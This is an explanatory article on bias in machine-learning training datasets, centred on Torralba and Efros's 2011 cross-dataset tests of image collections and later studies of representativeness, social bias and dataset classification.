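# Bias and skewed representation in machine-learning training datasets, from Torralba and Efros's 2011 critique onward

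## What it means for a dataset to be biased

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the part of the world its makers want it to represent. The difference matters because a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples. To build a model that tells bicycles from motorbikes, engineers collect labelled photographs and use a training procedure to find a rule that fits them, instead of writing the rule themselves. If most of the bicycle photographs come from shop catalogues, which show clean bicycles from the side, the procedure will find a rule that fits those bicycles but may fail on a rusty one lying in a ditch.

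Research on dataset bias picked up after 2011, when Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed that each of the well-known image datasets of the day had its own recognisable character. The largest collections have since grown to billions of images and trillions of words, most of them taken automatically from the web. In a second sense, more familiar from the news, a dataset is biased if it leaves out a group of people or stereotypes them. The two meanings overlap, but a dataset can be badly biased in one sense and barely biased in the other.

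### Training data and held-out data

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) use an imaginary loan-approval system to explain how teams usually train and test a model. A team collects records on 1,000 people. Each record has some inputs, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. In this case, the label is whether the person paid back a loan. The team uses 600 records as training data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. It uses another 100, the validation data, to help choose between versions of the model. It leaves the last 300, the test data, untouched until the end, then publishes the model's score on them.

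Validation and test data are both held-out data, meaning examples the model did not train on. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "will repay" and "will not repay". Its accuracy is the share of cases it gets right, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong.

Engineers hold data out because a model can simply memorise its training examples. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares this to a student who learns every past exam paper by heart and would get full marks on recycled questions, but might freeze at a new one. Engineers want to know the model's error on an endless stream of new cases. Nobody can compute that, so they estimate it from the error on held-out cases.

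The estimate depends on an assumption about two distributions, P and Q. P is the distribution of the training examples, that is, how often each kind of input appears with each label. Q is the distribution the model will meet in use. The standard theory assumes that P and Q are the same. Without some assumption of this kind, according to the textbook, "we would be dead in the water", because a sample from P need not reveal anything about Q.

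Shuffling 1,000 records and splitting them into three sets makes the sets resemble one another, but it doesn't make them resemble the world. If the records leave something out, it will be missing from both the training and test data, so the test score won't reveal the gap. A companion chapter, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, warns of models that do very well on test data and then fail when the data in use change. A better learning algorithm does not correct a dataset's bias. According to *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), even a "perfect" model, with no errors on validation data from the same source, would reproduce that bias.

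### The target population

The target population is the set of people, places or situations for which a dataset or model ought to work. Suresh and Guttag distinguish it from the sample that ends up in the dataset and from the use population, the cases to which the model is applied after release. Problems can arise when any of these differ. A team studying an infectious disease may be interested in all adults but have medical records only for those ill enough to come in for screening. A team may also sample its target population faithfully but then use the model on a different population. Data that represent Boston well may represent Indianapolis poorly, and Boston thirty years ago is a different population from Boston now.

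*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes a less obvious problem with the loan example. A lender can see whether someone repaid only if it lent them the money. Applicants it turned down have no label, so they drop out of the training data, even though the model will have to judge similar applicants in the future. Adding more records of past borrowers would not fill this gap.

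A dataset is biased relative to some target. Ten thousand photographs of Danish kitchens would be a fine dataset for a device sold only in Denmark and a poor one for a device sold everywhere. Older datasets had fairly narrow targets. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, recount how early datasets each defined a task, such as recognising the ten digits in MNIST, where the goal was to do well on MNIST itself.

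That changed after 2012, when researchers found that a neural network (the kind of model behind most modern AI) could train on one large image collection and then apply much of what it had learned to other tasks. This general training, done before a particular task is chosen, is called pre-training. The target for a pre-training collection is far more ambitious. Deng and colleagues (2009), who built the image collection ImageNet, wanted "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". Many later collections have no training and validation split, because they have no task of their own on which to score a model.

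It is very hard to check whether a dataset matches so wide a target. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), written for engineers who must certify safety-critical systems, observes that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. There is no complete list of the world's images, or of everything people write. This is a large part of why researchers so often compare datasets with each other instead of with the world, and it contributes to a longer-running dispute over whether any dataset could be neutral.

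The word "representative" is ambiguous. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found six uses of it in 1979, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) applies their list to machine learning. People sometimes use the word only as praise. The paper cites a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia whose documentation claimed, without supporting argument, that the data were "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information."

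The two meanings of "representative" that matter most here conflict. A *miniature* keeps the proportions of the population, so if 5% of people belong to a group, 5% of the records do too. A sample with good *coverage* has enough records from every relevant group, whatever the proportions. In a sample of 1,000, a miniature gives the 5% group 50 records, while a sample built for coverage might give it 500. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) finds that machine-learning researchers use the word both ways, some to mean a proportionate match and others to mean equal numbers from each group. A miniature also has very few records that combine uncommon traits. If two independent traits each occur in 5% of people, only about two or three people in a sample of 1,000 will have both.

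### Two senses of bias

Liu and He distinguish the two senses of bias using the example of a dataset of indoor furniture. It is mostly free of social bias because it contains hardly any people to leave out or stereotype. As a representation of the world, however, it is extremely biased because it has no weather, animals or streets. Dataset bias in this sense concerns how well a collection covers its target, and researchers often study it by comparing collections. Social bias concerns groups of people and can exist within a single dataset, without comparison to another.

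A dataset can also represent the world accurately and still be biased. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier draft of their framework, Suresh and Guttag note that in 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. A collection of photographs of chief executives with the same proportion of women would match the Fortune 500, but it would also teach a model that chief executives are men. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. Measuring how closely the data match the world can't settle whether such a bias does harm, and they think that people, including those the result affects, have to judge that.

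Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about crime. Arrest records are a statistically biased measure of crime if police target some groups more than others. Perfect measurement would remove that statistical bias, but in their view the data would still be biased in the moral sense, because crime rates also reflect social conditions and decisions about what to count as a crime.

Social bias comes in several forms, and counting the people in each group reveals only the most obvious. *Biased Heritage* (2025), a study of facial-expression datasets, separates *representational* bias, where a group is scarce or absent overall, from *stereotypical* bias, where the mix of groups differs from one label to another. For example, a dataset of 1,000 women and 1,000 men is balanced overall, but if 700 of the women are labelled "happy" and 700 of the men "angry", a classifier could still learn to associate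 men's faces with anger.

*Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) adds *intersectional* bias, which is visible only when traits are examined together. A dataset of 500 women under sixty and 500 men over sixty is half female and half over sixty, but it contains no women over sixty.

Often both senses apply. A face dataset with few old people in it covers its target badly and also under-represents a group. The source of the skew still matters, because different causes need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague whose hiring model marks women down also adds more data on women, but his model doesn't improve. His labels are ratings that people gave to past candidates, and if the raters undervalued women, more ratings from the same source will repeat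 the error.

Suresh and Guttag call the harm *allocative* when a system withholds an opportunity, such as a loan or job, and *representational* when it stigmatises or stereotypes people. A language model that repeats a cliché about women causes representational harm even if no decision follows.

### How an average conceals a group

Under-representation can do harm even when the sampling is faultless. Suppose a medical dataset is meant to represent adults aged 18 to 40, 5% of whom are pregnant. Suresh and Guttag point out that even a perfect sample would include few pregnant patients, so a model will probably be less reliable for them. The usual way of reporting results makes this easy to miss.

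Suppose the model has an error rate of 2% on the 95% of patients who are not pregnant and 30% on the 5% who are. The overall error is each group's error weighted by its share:

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%

The model makes 34 mistakes on 1,000 test cases, and 15 of those mistakes are on the 50 pregnant patients. Its error rate for pregnant patients is therefore 30%, but a reader who sees only the overall rate of 3.4% will think the model is rather good.

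A team that picks its model by the overall validation score also has little reason to work on the minority group. Cutting the majority's error from 2% to 1% lowers the overall error to 2.45%. To get the same gain from the minority alone, the team would have to cut that group's error from 30% to 11%.

A model's error can depend on the mix of patients. The same model has an error of 2% on held-out data with no pregnant patients and 16% in a clinic where half the patients are pregnant. Suresh and Guttag use the term "evaluation bias" for a test set that fails to represent parts of the use population.

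The obvious remedy is to report each group's error separately, but this requires enough cases from each group. With only 50 pregnant patients in the test set, chance alone could move their measured error rate of 30% by about 13 percentage points either way. This is a good argument for building a test set with enough cases from every group rather than one that matches the population's proportions, as long as anyone who quotes an overall figure weights the groups by their real shares.

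### The collections that recur

A handful of collections recur in this research. Some contain images, some contain text, and several contain image–text pairs, which are pictures with the captions or other words that accompany them online. The sizes given below for the image collections are from Liu and He.

ImageNet is the oldest of the image collections. According to its website, the full dataset has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, but most published results use a 1,000-category subset, divided into 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images. ImageNet's makers found the images through internet searches, and people labelled them by hand, according to the UCI dataset repository.

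Nearly all text datasets come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Most developers filter the raw pages before training on them, and C4 and FineWeb are two of the resulting datasets. In the table, the size of C4 comes from the software vendor ZeroEntropy, and the size of FineWeb comes from *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a snapshot is a single crawl.

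| Collection | Size | Source | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 14 million images | Internet image search | Testing image classifiers; later also pre-training |
| YFCC | 100 million images | Flickr, a photo-sharing site | Pre-training image models |
| Conceptual Captions (CC) | 12 million image–text pairs | Web pages | Pre-training image models |
| WIT | 11.5 million image–text pairs | Wikipedia | Pre-training image models |
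| DataComp | 1 billion image–text pairs | Common Crawl | Pre-training image models |
| LAION | 2 billion image–text pairs in the version Liu and He used | Common Crawl | Pre-training image models |
| Common Crawl | Over 10 petabytes; about 2 billion pages per crawl | Automatic copying of web pages | Raw material for other collections |
| C4 | 305 gigabytes of text | One Common Crawl snapshot | Training Google's T5 language models |
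| FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | Pre-training language models |

Four of the other eight collections are drawn from Common Crawl, as is training data for many of the models people use. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023, which found that at least 64% were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. Anything the crawl misses is likely to be missing from all of these sources, so comparing them with one another will not reveal the gap. The crawl is also not a random sample of the web. Its software skips sites whose owners have disallowed it and crawls pages near the well-linked core of the web first, so a page with almost no links to it is less likely to appear in any of the four collections.

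## Torralba and Efros's 2011 tests of image datasets

In 2011, well before the web-scale collections existed, Antonio Torralba of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Alexei Efros, then at Carnegie Mellon University, ran four tests on the best-known datasets for object recognition (naming or finding the things in a photograph). *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* asked whether datasets built to sample the visual world did so. Computer-vision researchers had long graded algorithms on datasets, but "nobody has dared to evaluate them", Torralba and Efros said in slides that a University of Washington computer-vision seminar, *CSE 590V* (2011), reused that autumn.

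Torralba and Efros conceded early on that "bias-free" means little without a specified observer and task. A wandering person and a wandering bird see quite different things, so a dataset that suits one would not suit the other. They took the observer to be a person in the kinds of places people normally go and the task to be spotting common objects, which was roughly the target of most datasets at the time.

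Even with a fixed target, Torralba and Efros had no unbiased sample of the world to check the datasets against, so they compared the datasets with one another instead. Such comparisons can show that two datasets differ, or that a model trained on one fails on the other, but not which dataset represents the world more accurately.

### How the datasets came about

Torralba and Efros describe the history of image datasets as a series of reactions, since the makers of each new dataset were usually unhappy with the previous ones.

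| Dataset | Contents | What its makers were reacting against |
|---|---|---|
| Lena (1972) | One photograph, scanned from *Playboy* | Dull, carefully controlled laboratory images |
| COIL-100 | 100 household objects on a black background | Hand-built object models, mostly of staplers |
| Corel, 15 Scenes | Professional photographs | Plain backgrounds like those in COIL-100 |
| Caltech-101 | 101 kinds of object, found through Google and cleaned by hand | The professional polish of Corel |
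| MSRC, LabelMe | Complex scenes with many objects | Single objects in the middle of the frame |
| PASCAL VOC | Photographs for a yearly recognition contest | Lax standards of training and testing |
| Tiny Images, ImageNet, SUN09 | Very large collections from the internet | Datasets too small for the complexity of the world |

Torralba and Efros saw some progress, but also "a bit of a vicious cycle", in which researchers reject a dataset for its biases and then build a new one with much the same biases in a different form. Ponce, Berg and colleagues had already objected in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (2006) that most Caltech-101 images show a centred object in a stereotypical pose with little clutter. By then the dataset was the de facto standard for recognising many kinds of object, and people kept using it despite such complaints.

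In contests, researchers also tune their methods over the years to the quirks of a popular benchmark, which Torralba and Efros call "creeping overfitting". The organisers of PASCAL VOC dealt with this by changing the images every year from 2005 to 2007 and keeping the test answers secret from 2008. These rules are sensible, but they don't address dataset bias, because the test images still come from the same source.

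### Name That Dataset

The paper opens with a game in which the player sees three images from each of twelve datasets and matches each set of three to its dataset's name. The twelve are those in the table, apart from Lena, plus Caltech-256 and a set of car images from the University of Illinois (UIUC). If every dataset were a fair sample of the same visual world, the game would be very hard. Most people in Torralba and Efros's laboratories got more than 75% right. Visitors also played it at the 2011 conference where the paper appeared, and Torralba and Efros report on their project page that the winner, the computer-vision professor Lana Lazebnik, got every answer right.

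Torralba and Efros then trained a program to name the dataset an image came from. For most vision programs in 2011, researchers chose a descriptor, a fixed recipe for turning an image into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on those numbers rather than directly on pixels. Torralba and Efros tried four descriptors. Two were thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels, one grey and one in colour. The third, called gist, summarises the overall layout of a scene, and the fourth counts how often various small patterns of edges appear. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which treats each list of numbers as a point in space and finds the flat boundary that separates two groups of points by the widest margin. With twelve datasets, it needed twelve boundaries, each separating one dataset from the rest.

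Torralba and Efros trained the program on 1,000 random images from each dataset, then tested how often it could identify the source of 300 new images from each. They repeated this 20 times. With the best descriptor, the program was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% (one in twelve) by chance. Each run used 3,600 test images, which kept sampling noise to a point or two, so chance can't explain the result. Accuracy was still rising when the training images ran out. The 39% is best read as a minimum, because the descriptors were crude and the training set was small.

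The scores of 75 percent for people and 39 percent for the program are not directly comparable. The people saw three images per dataset, and Torralba and Efros had picked the ones their classifier distinguished most easily. The program had to assign single images, drawn at random, to their datasets.

The program tended to confuse datasets of scenes with one another, and likewise datasets of single objects. Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 were hard to tell apart, as one would expect. Torralba and Efros accept that a good part of each dataset's signature comes from what its makers set out to collect, such as city streets or countryside, professional photographs or holiday snaps. Datasets of streets and teapots would be easy to distinguish even if both were excellent.

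To reduce the effect of these different aims, they cut out the cars from five datasets and repeated the test on cars alone. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% by chance. The most recognisable Caltech-101 cars appear in side view. ImageNet's are often racing cars, PASCAL's appear from unusual angles, and in LabelMe small objects often block part of the car.

This is good evidence that the datasets differ in more than subject matter, but it doesn't show that the differences do any harm. A classifier might identify a dataset from the sharpness or colour balance of its images, which need not affect anyone's ability to recognise a car, and the 2011 experiment doesn't rule this out. Researchers have since used the test on images ranging from licence plates to brain scans, as *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) recounts, and they still disagree about what it measures.

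### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Cross-dataset generalisation is closer to what engineers care about. If the datasets all sampled the same world, a program trained on one should do about as well on the others. Torralba and Efros complained that almost nobody had checked this. After publication, they heard of a few "heroic efforts" and listed them on the project page.

Torralba and Efros chose six datasets in active use (SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC) and two objects that all six contained, "car" and "person". They tested classification, which means picking out whole images that contain the object, and detection, which means picking out the rectangular regions that contain it. For both tasks they used standard methods of the time, support vector machines with hand-designed descriptors.

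Some of the datasets were small, which limited how many images Torralba and Efros could use. For classification, each program trained on 500 images with the object and 2,000 without it, and was tested on 50 with it and 1,000 without. For detection, each program trained on 100 examples of the object and 1,000 of other things, and was tested on 10 examples of the object and 20,000 of other things. Torralba and Efros averaged the results of 20 test runs.

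The score is average precision. The program ranks all the test images by its confidence that each contains a car. At each image that does contain a car, precision is the share of images up to and including that one that contain cars, and the score is the average of these shares. If there are two car images, ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random ranking of 1,050 images, 50 of which contain cars, would score about 5%.

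These are the results for car classification:

| Dataset | Its own program on its own test | Its own program on the other five tests | The other five programs on its test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 34.1 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

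For car classification, the average score falls from 53.4 when models are tested on the dataset they were trained on to 27.5 on other datasets. According to Torralba and Efros, a drop of that size would turn the winner of the PASCAL contest into one of the worst entries. The average also falls from 72.4 to 44.8 for car detection, from 43.7 to 23.4 for person classification and from 71.1 to 45.6 for person detection.

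Caltech-101 and MSRC inflate the average score for programs tested on the same dataset they were trained on, since programs trained on either one do extremely well on its own test images and badly on those from other datasets. But even with both removed, as training sets and as test sets, the car classification score still falls by about two-fifths, from 38.7 on the same dataset to 22.6 on others.

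Some "person" classifiers averaged higher scores on other datasets than on their own because two of the other datasets, Caltech-101 and MSRC, are very easy tests. PASCAL's classifier scored 20.7 on its own dataset and averaged 27.1 on the others, while ImageNet's scored 20.7 and averaged 33.9. ImageNet's classifier scored 76.7 on Caltech-101 and 61.0 on MSRC, but only 8.9 on SUN09, 11.1 on LabelMe and 11.8 on PASCAL. Its average on those last three is about half its score on its own dataset.

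A fairer comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training set, so that every program is tested on the same images. Six test sets, two objects and two tasks make 24 such comparisons. The program trained on the test set's own dataset scored highest in 20 of them and was less than two points behind the best in the other four. This advantage is probably the paper's most reliable result. The individual scores are much less certain, because a detection test with ten real cars is too small to rank two programs three points apart, and the tests covered only two kinds of object.

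The paper also gives each result as a percentage drop from the home score. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, point out that this can mislead, because a 75% drop from a score of 100 is very different from a 75% drop from 25. In one of their own experiments, a classifier trained on Caltech-256 with older descriptors recognised 25% of images at home and 12% elsewhere. With descriptors from a neural network, the figures were 73% and 38%. The percentage drop shrank slightly, from 52% to 48%, while the gap grew from 13 points to 35. They prefer a measure that starts from the gap between S, the home score, and O, the average score on the other datasets:

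CD = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − O)/100))

A CD of 0.5 means no gap, and higher values mean a larger one. Neither measure is much use when a classifier scores poorly on test images from its own dataset, as ImageNet's person classifier does.

### Four sources of bias

Most of these datasets came from the internet, so it is a little surprising that they differ so much. Torralba and Efros name four likely causes.

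Selection bias comes from which images a team gathers. A keyword search returns particular kinds of pictures, and people don't photograph the world evenly. In their slides, Torralba and Efros put Flickr photos of Paris beside Google Street View images of the city, and remark that people like to take pictures on vacation.

Capture bias comes from how people take photographs. They nearly always put the object in the middle, for example. When Torralba and Efros searched Google for "mug", almost every mug had its handle on the right. Photographers everywhere may share habits like these, in which case comparing datasets would understate capture bias.

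Label bias comes from vague categories and from annotators who label the same thing differently. For example, one annotator may choose "grass" where another chooses "lawn", or "painting" where another chooses "picture".

Negative set bias comes from a dataset's examples of what a category is not. To learn "car", a program needs pictures of things that aren't cars, and a dataset can hold only a tiny sample of those.

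The grid of scores combines the effects of all four causes, so it can't show how much each contributes. Later work gives a rough idea for label bias. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained a standard neural network on each of four newer datasets and tested it on all four. Counting only the categories shared by the training and test datasets, average precision was about 32 on the dataset used for training and 12 on the others. When they also accepted correct boxes labelled with near-synonyms, scores on the other datasets rose by only one to four points, so mismatched names accounted for a small part of the drop, at least for those datasets.

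### What counts as "not a car"

Torralba and Efros tested negative set bias separately. They trained a car detector on cars and non-cars from one dataset, as before, then tested it on cars from that dataset and non-cars pooled from all six. They kept the number of non-cars the same so that chance performance wouldn't change. If non-cars were alike across the datasets, the detector's score should have stayed the same.

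For three datasets, detector scores fell by about a fifth when the test included negative examples from the other datasets. The car detector's score dropped from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL, and the person detectors showed similar drops. The other datasets evidently contained things that these detectors misclassified as cars or people because their training data had included nothing similar.

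MSRC's scores fell by only 6% or 7% and Caltech-101's did not change, probably because their objects are so easy to spot that the background hardly matters. ImageNet's scores rose, from 60.5 to 65.2 for cars, which Torralba and Efros attributed to the great variety of ImageNet's own negative examples. The pool was only a stand-in for the rest of the world.

Neural networks did not remove this bias. Tommasi and colleagues trained a "cow" classifier on a Microsoft collection, using neural-network descriptors. It scored 97.7 on that collection and an average of 21 on three other datasets. When they kept the other datasets' cow images but took the non-cow images from the Microsoft collection, the average rose to 57. Unfamiliar non-cow images therefore accounted for nearly half of the gap for that classifier. The effect varied a lot, and the same substitution slightly lowered the score of a classifier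 trained on PASCAL.

A harder question is whether a dataset has enough negatives to make a program learn to recognize the object itself. In Torralba and Efros's example, nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water, so a program can score well by finding water. To prevent this, the dataset would need many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats. Torralba and Efros had no way to test at scale whether datasets have enough negatives, and they left the question open.

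In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared an older kind of classifier with a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007. Their method works backwards from a classifier's final score, dividing it among the pixels that contributed to it. The two classifiers had fairly similar average precision on boats, 71 for the older one and 77 for the network, but most of the older classifier's score came from the water below the boat, while most of the network's came from the boat.

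The problem was worse for horses. The two classifiers scored about one point apart, yet nearly all of the older classifier's score on one horse photograph came from a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. The same corner stood out in its average over many horse images. A test set from the same source contains the same tags and the same water, so a classifier's score on that set does not reveal that it relies on them.

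### What a borrowed image is worth

An engineer who runs short of PASCAL cars might borrow some from LabelMe. Torralba and Efros wanted to put a price on this. Write AP_ij(n) for the average precision of a program that trains on n examples from dataset i and takes its test on dataset j. The sample value of an example from i on j's test is the number α for which

AP_jj(n) = AP_ij(n/α)

A program trained on n examples from the home dataset reaches the same score as one trained on n/α borrowed examples. If α is 0.5, it takes two borrowed examples to match one home example. On a graph of score against the number of examples, plotted on a logarithmic scale, the borrowed curve looks like the home curve shifted to the right, and the size of the shift gives α. A single value of α makes sense only if the shift is about the same all along the curve.

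On PASCAL's test, a LabelMe car was worth 0.26 PASCAL cars. PASCAL VOC 2007 had 1,250 cars for training. Scores grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so even a modest gain of perhaps 10 points would take about ten times as many, or 12,500 PASCAL cars. In LabelMe cars, that is

12,500 / 0.26 ≈ 48,000

which the paper rounds to 50,000.

Torralba and Efros estimated how much a car image from one dataset was worth as training data for a program tested on another. In every case they measured, it was worth less than a car image from the test's own dataset, although a varied dataset could in principle teach a program more. The values were also asymmetric. A PASCAL car was worth 0.88 ImageNet cars on ImageNet's test, but an ImageNet car was worth only 0.40 PASCAL cars on PASCAL's. On Caltech-101's test, cars from the other datasets were worth nothing. Torralba and Efros judged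 the datasets of the day "better than nothing, but not by much" as training data for the real world.

The direction of these results is believable, since it agrees with the grid of scores. The exact values are not very reliable, because they cover only one object and one type of detector, and the figure of 50,000 comes from extending a curve far beyond PASCAL's 1,250 examples.

Adding data from another dataset can even make a model worse. In the follow-up *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012), Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, including Torralba and Efros, proposed a training method to correct for bias. They also compared car classifiers trained on one dataset with a classifier trained on four pooled datasets. The pooled classifier had more data but scored lower on all four tests, averaging 69.9 against 74.3. *When More is Less* (2023) found a similar effect with chest X-rays. In 43% of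 the settings tested, adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of patients, even though the test included patients from both hospitals. A model trained on the combined data can learn to detect which hospital an X-ray came from and use that as a clue to the diagnosis.

Borrowed data looks far better when there is very little of the right kind. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked much the same question about language models. They took models that had already trained on ordinary text, trained them further on code in the programming language Python, and worked out how much extra Python a model starting from nothing would have needed to do as well. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, it followed the formula

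D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the amount of Python used, N is the size of the model and k is a constant. For a small model with 300,000 characters of Python, the earlier training on text was worth about 1,000 times that, or 300 million characters. The text came to 24 billion characters, so at that point it took about 80 characters of text to do the work of one character of Python.

The exponent 0.18 means that the benefit grows much more slowly than the supply of Python. With ten times as much Python, the multiplier would shrink from 1,000 to about 150. With a lot of Python, small models that had trained on text first did worse than those that hadn't. The value of data from another source therefore depends on how much target data there is, so it can't be represented by a single α.

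### Whether to blame the data or the algorithms

Torralba and Efros themselves raise a possible defense of the datasets, which is that the programs were at fault. A child learns to see in a handful of rooms and streets, a very biased sample of the world, yet copes well in a new town. On this view, a good algorithm would learn what a car is from almost any collection of car images, and the programs of 2011 were bad at doing so.

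Torralba and Efros thought this was partly right but understated the data's role. If every "car" in a dataset is a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm can learn that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car, because the dataset doesn't contain that information. In their slides, they also mock a response they attribute to machine learning, which is that bias is to be expected, so one should always train and test on the same dataset. That is fine if only the dataset matters, but a vision dataset is supposed to represent something outside itself.

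Algorithms have improved in the fifteen years since, and the boat results give the defender's argument some support. On the same test photographs, the neural network relied on the boat, while the older classifier relied on the water. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the better algorithm, because the network had also trained on ImageNet before PASCAL and so had more data.

Tommasi and colleagues found that neural-network descriptors raised the score of a cow classifier trained on the Microsoft collection from 52.5 to 97.7 on that collection, but raised its average on other datasets only from 9 to 21. By contrast, a car classifier trained on pictures of toys scored above 90 on the Microsoft collection's real cars. The network behind the descriptors had been trained on a thousand ImageNet categories, which included cars but not cows, so the improvement may come as much from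 ImageNet's pictures as from the algorithm.

More recent networks still perform poorly across datasets. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) used four of them to flag unusual events in surveillance video. The score is the probability that the system ranks a random abnormal frame above a random normal one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The average was 0.704 on the dataset used for calibration and 0.499 on the others. This task is especially hard because what is normal for one camera may be unusual for another, and no descriptor could account for this without information about each camera. The detectors of Chakraborty and colleagues, which looked for ordinary things like cars and people, still worked to some extent on other datasets, but their scores fell by more than half.

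The image features used in 2011 explain why the paper's scores are low, but not why they drop when a classifier is tested on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. The 27.5 figure is therefore not a good estimate of how well a modern car classifier would do on other datasets. Classifiers built with newer methods still do better on the dataset they were trained on than on others.

### Advice to people building datasets

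Torralba and Efros judged Caltech-101 extremely biased and said it "should have been retired long ago". They considered MSRC little better, but thought PASCAL, ImageNet and SUN09 had done comparatively well. They suggested that anyone with a new dataset run all four tests on it before release. The tests would not find every bias, but they might catch the main ones before other people had worked with the dataset for years.

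To reduce selection bias, Torralba and Efros recommended drawing on several sources, such as search engines in different countries. They considered it better still to start with a large set of unlabelled images and pay people online to label them, so that images are not selected by keyword. They noted that datasets gathered automatically had done better than those picked by hand.

To reduce capture bias, Torralba and Efros mostly proposed altering the images by flipping them left to right, shifting or stretching them slightly, or cropping them automatically so that the object isn't always in the middle. Flipping fixes the excess of mugs with the handle on the right, but it also turns any writing backwards. None of these changes can add a view that nobody photographed, such as the back of a car.

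The simplest way to reduce bias in the negative set is to add negatives from other datasets. Mark Everingham of PASCAL suggested another method, which is to run existing programs over a huge unlabelled collection, gather the images they classify as cars, and have people remove the real cars. The resulting dataset would also be biased, because it would be unusually hard for those particular programs.

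Torralba and Efros had no specific advice on label bias, but in their slides they expected the trend towards larger datasets to ease the problem.

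## Telling modern image collections apart, and what that shows

Datasets grew much larger after 2011, as Torralba and Efros expected, and programs got much better at telling them apart. Whether this means the new datasets are badly biased depends on what dataset classification can measure.

### The best possible score

Take two datasets, A and B. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of them, draws a random image from it and asks a classifier to name the source. Write A(x) and B(x) for the shares of the two datasets that a given image x makes up. The best strategy is always to name the dataset in which x is more common, and its accuracy is

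½ × Σ max(A(x), B(x))

where the sum runs over all possible images. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Over all images, the averages add up to 1, and the half-gaps add up to a quantity called the total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |A(x) − B(x)|

TV is 0 if the datasets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The best possible accuracy is therefore

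½ × (1 + TV) = ½ + TV/2

Suppose 70% of A's images and 40% of B's are outdoor scenes, and the datasets are otherwise alike. The proportions of outdoor and indoor images each differ by 0.3, so the total variation distance (TV) is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, and the best possible accuracy is 65%. A classifier reaches this accuracy by answering "A" for every outdoor image and "B" for every indoor one, which is right for 70% of A and 60% of B, even though every image could be ordinary in either dataset.

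Real classifiers may fall short of this limit, so a score on held-out images gives only a lower bound on TV. A low score could mean that the datasets are similar or that the classifier is weak.

TV also counts every kind of difference equally. If A and B held the same photographs but B's makers had compressed theirs more heavily, a classifier that could detect the compression would score close to 100%.

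The opposite problem arises when two datasets leave out the same thing. Suppose a third of the target population consists of rural scenes, and neither A nor B contains any, but both sample the rest faithfully. TV between A and B is 0, so no classifier can beat 50%. Yet each dataset is 1/3 away from the target in TV. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) acknowledge in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* that dataset classification can reveal bias only by comparing datasets.

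A high score does show that at least one of the two collections is some distance from the target. TV obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to B is at most the distance from A to the target plus the distance from the target to B. If the TV between A and B is 0.3, at least one of them must be 0.15 or more from the target, whatever the target is. In the example, that holds for any true share of outdoor scenes.

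### From twelve small datasets to three huge ones

Tommasi and colleagues repeated the test in 2015 on twelve datasets and found that descriptors from a neural network separated them much better than older descriptors did. Three of the datasets came from laboratories, which made part of the task easy. Tommasi and colleagues also point out that the result is hard to interpret because the datasets covered different categories of object, so they took four datasets and balanced them across 40 shared categories. SUN, a dataset of scenes, was still easy to pick out, and the neural-network descriptors also made the three object datasets easier to separate.

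They also found that how easily two datasets can be told apart is a poor guide to whether a model trained on one will work on the other. The dataset classifier almost never confused the dataset of toys with the Microsoft collection, yet their car classifier had transferred so well between the two.

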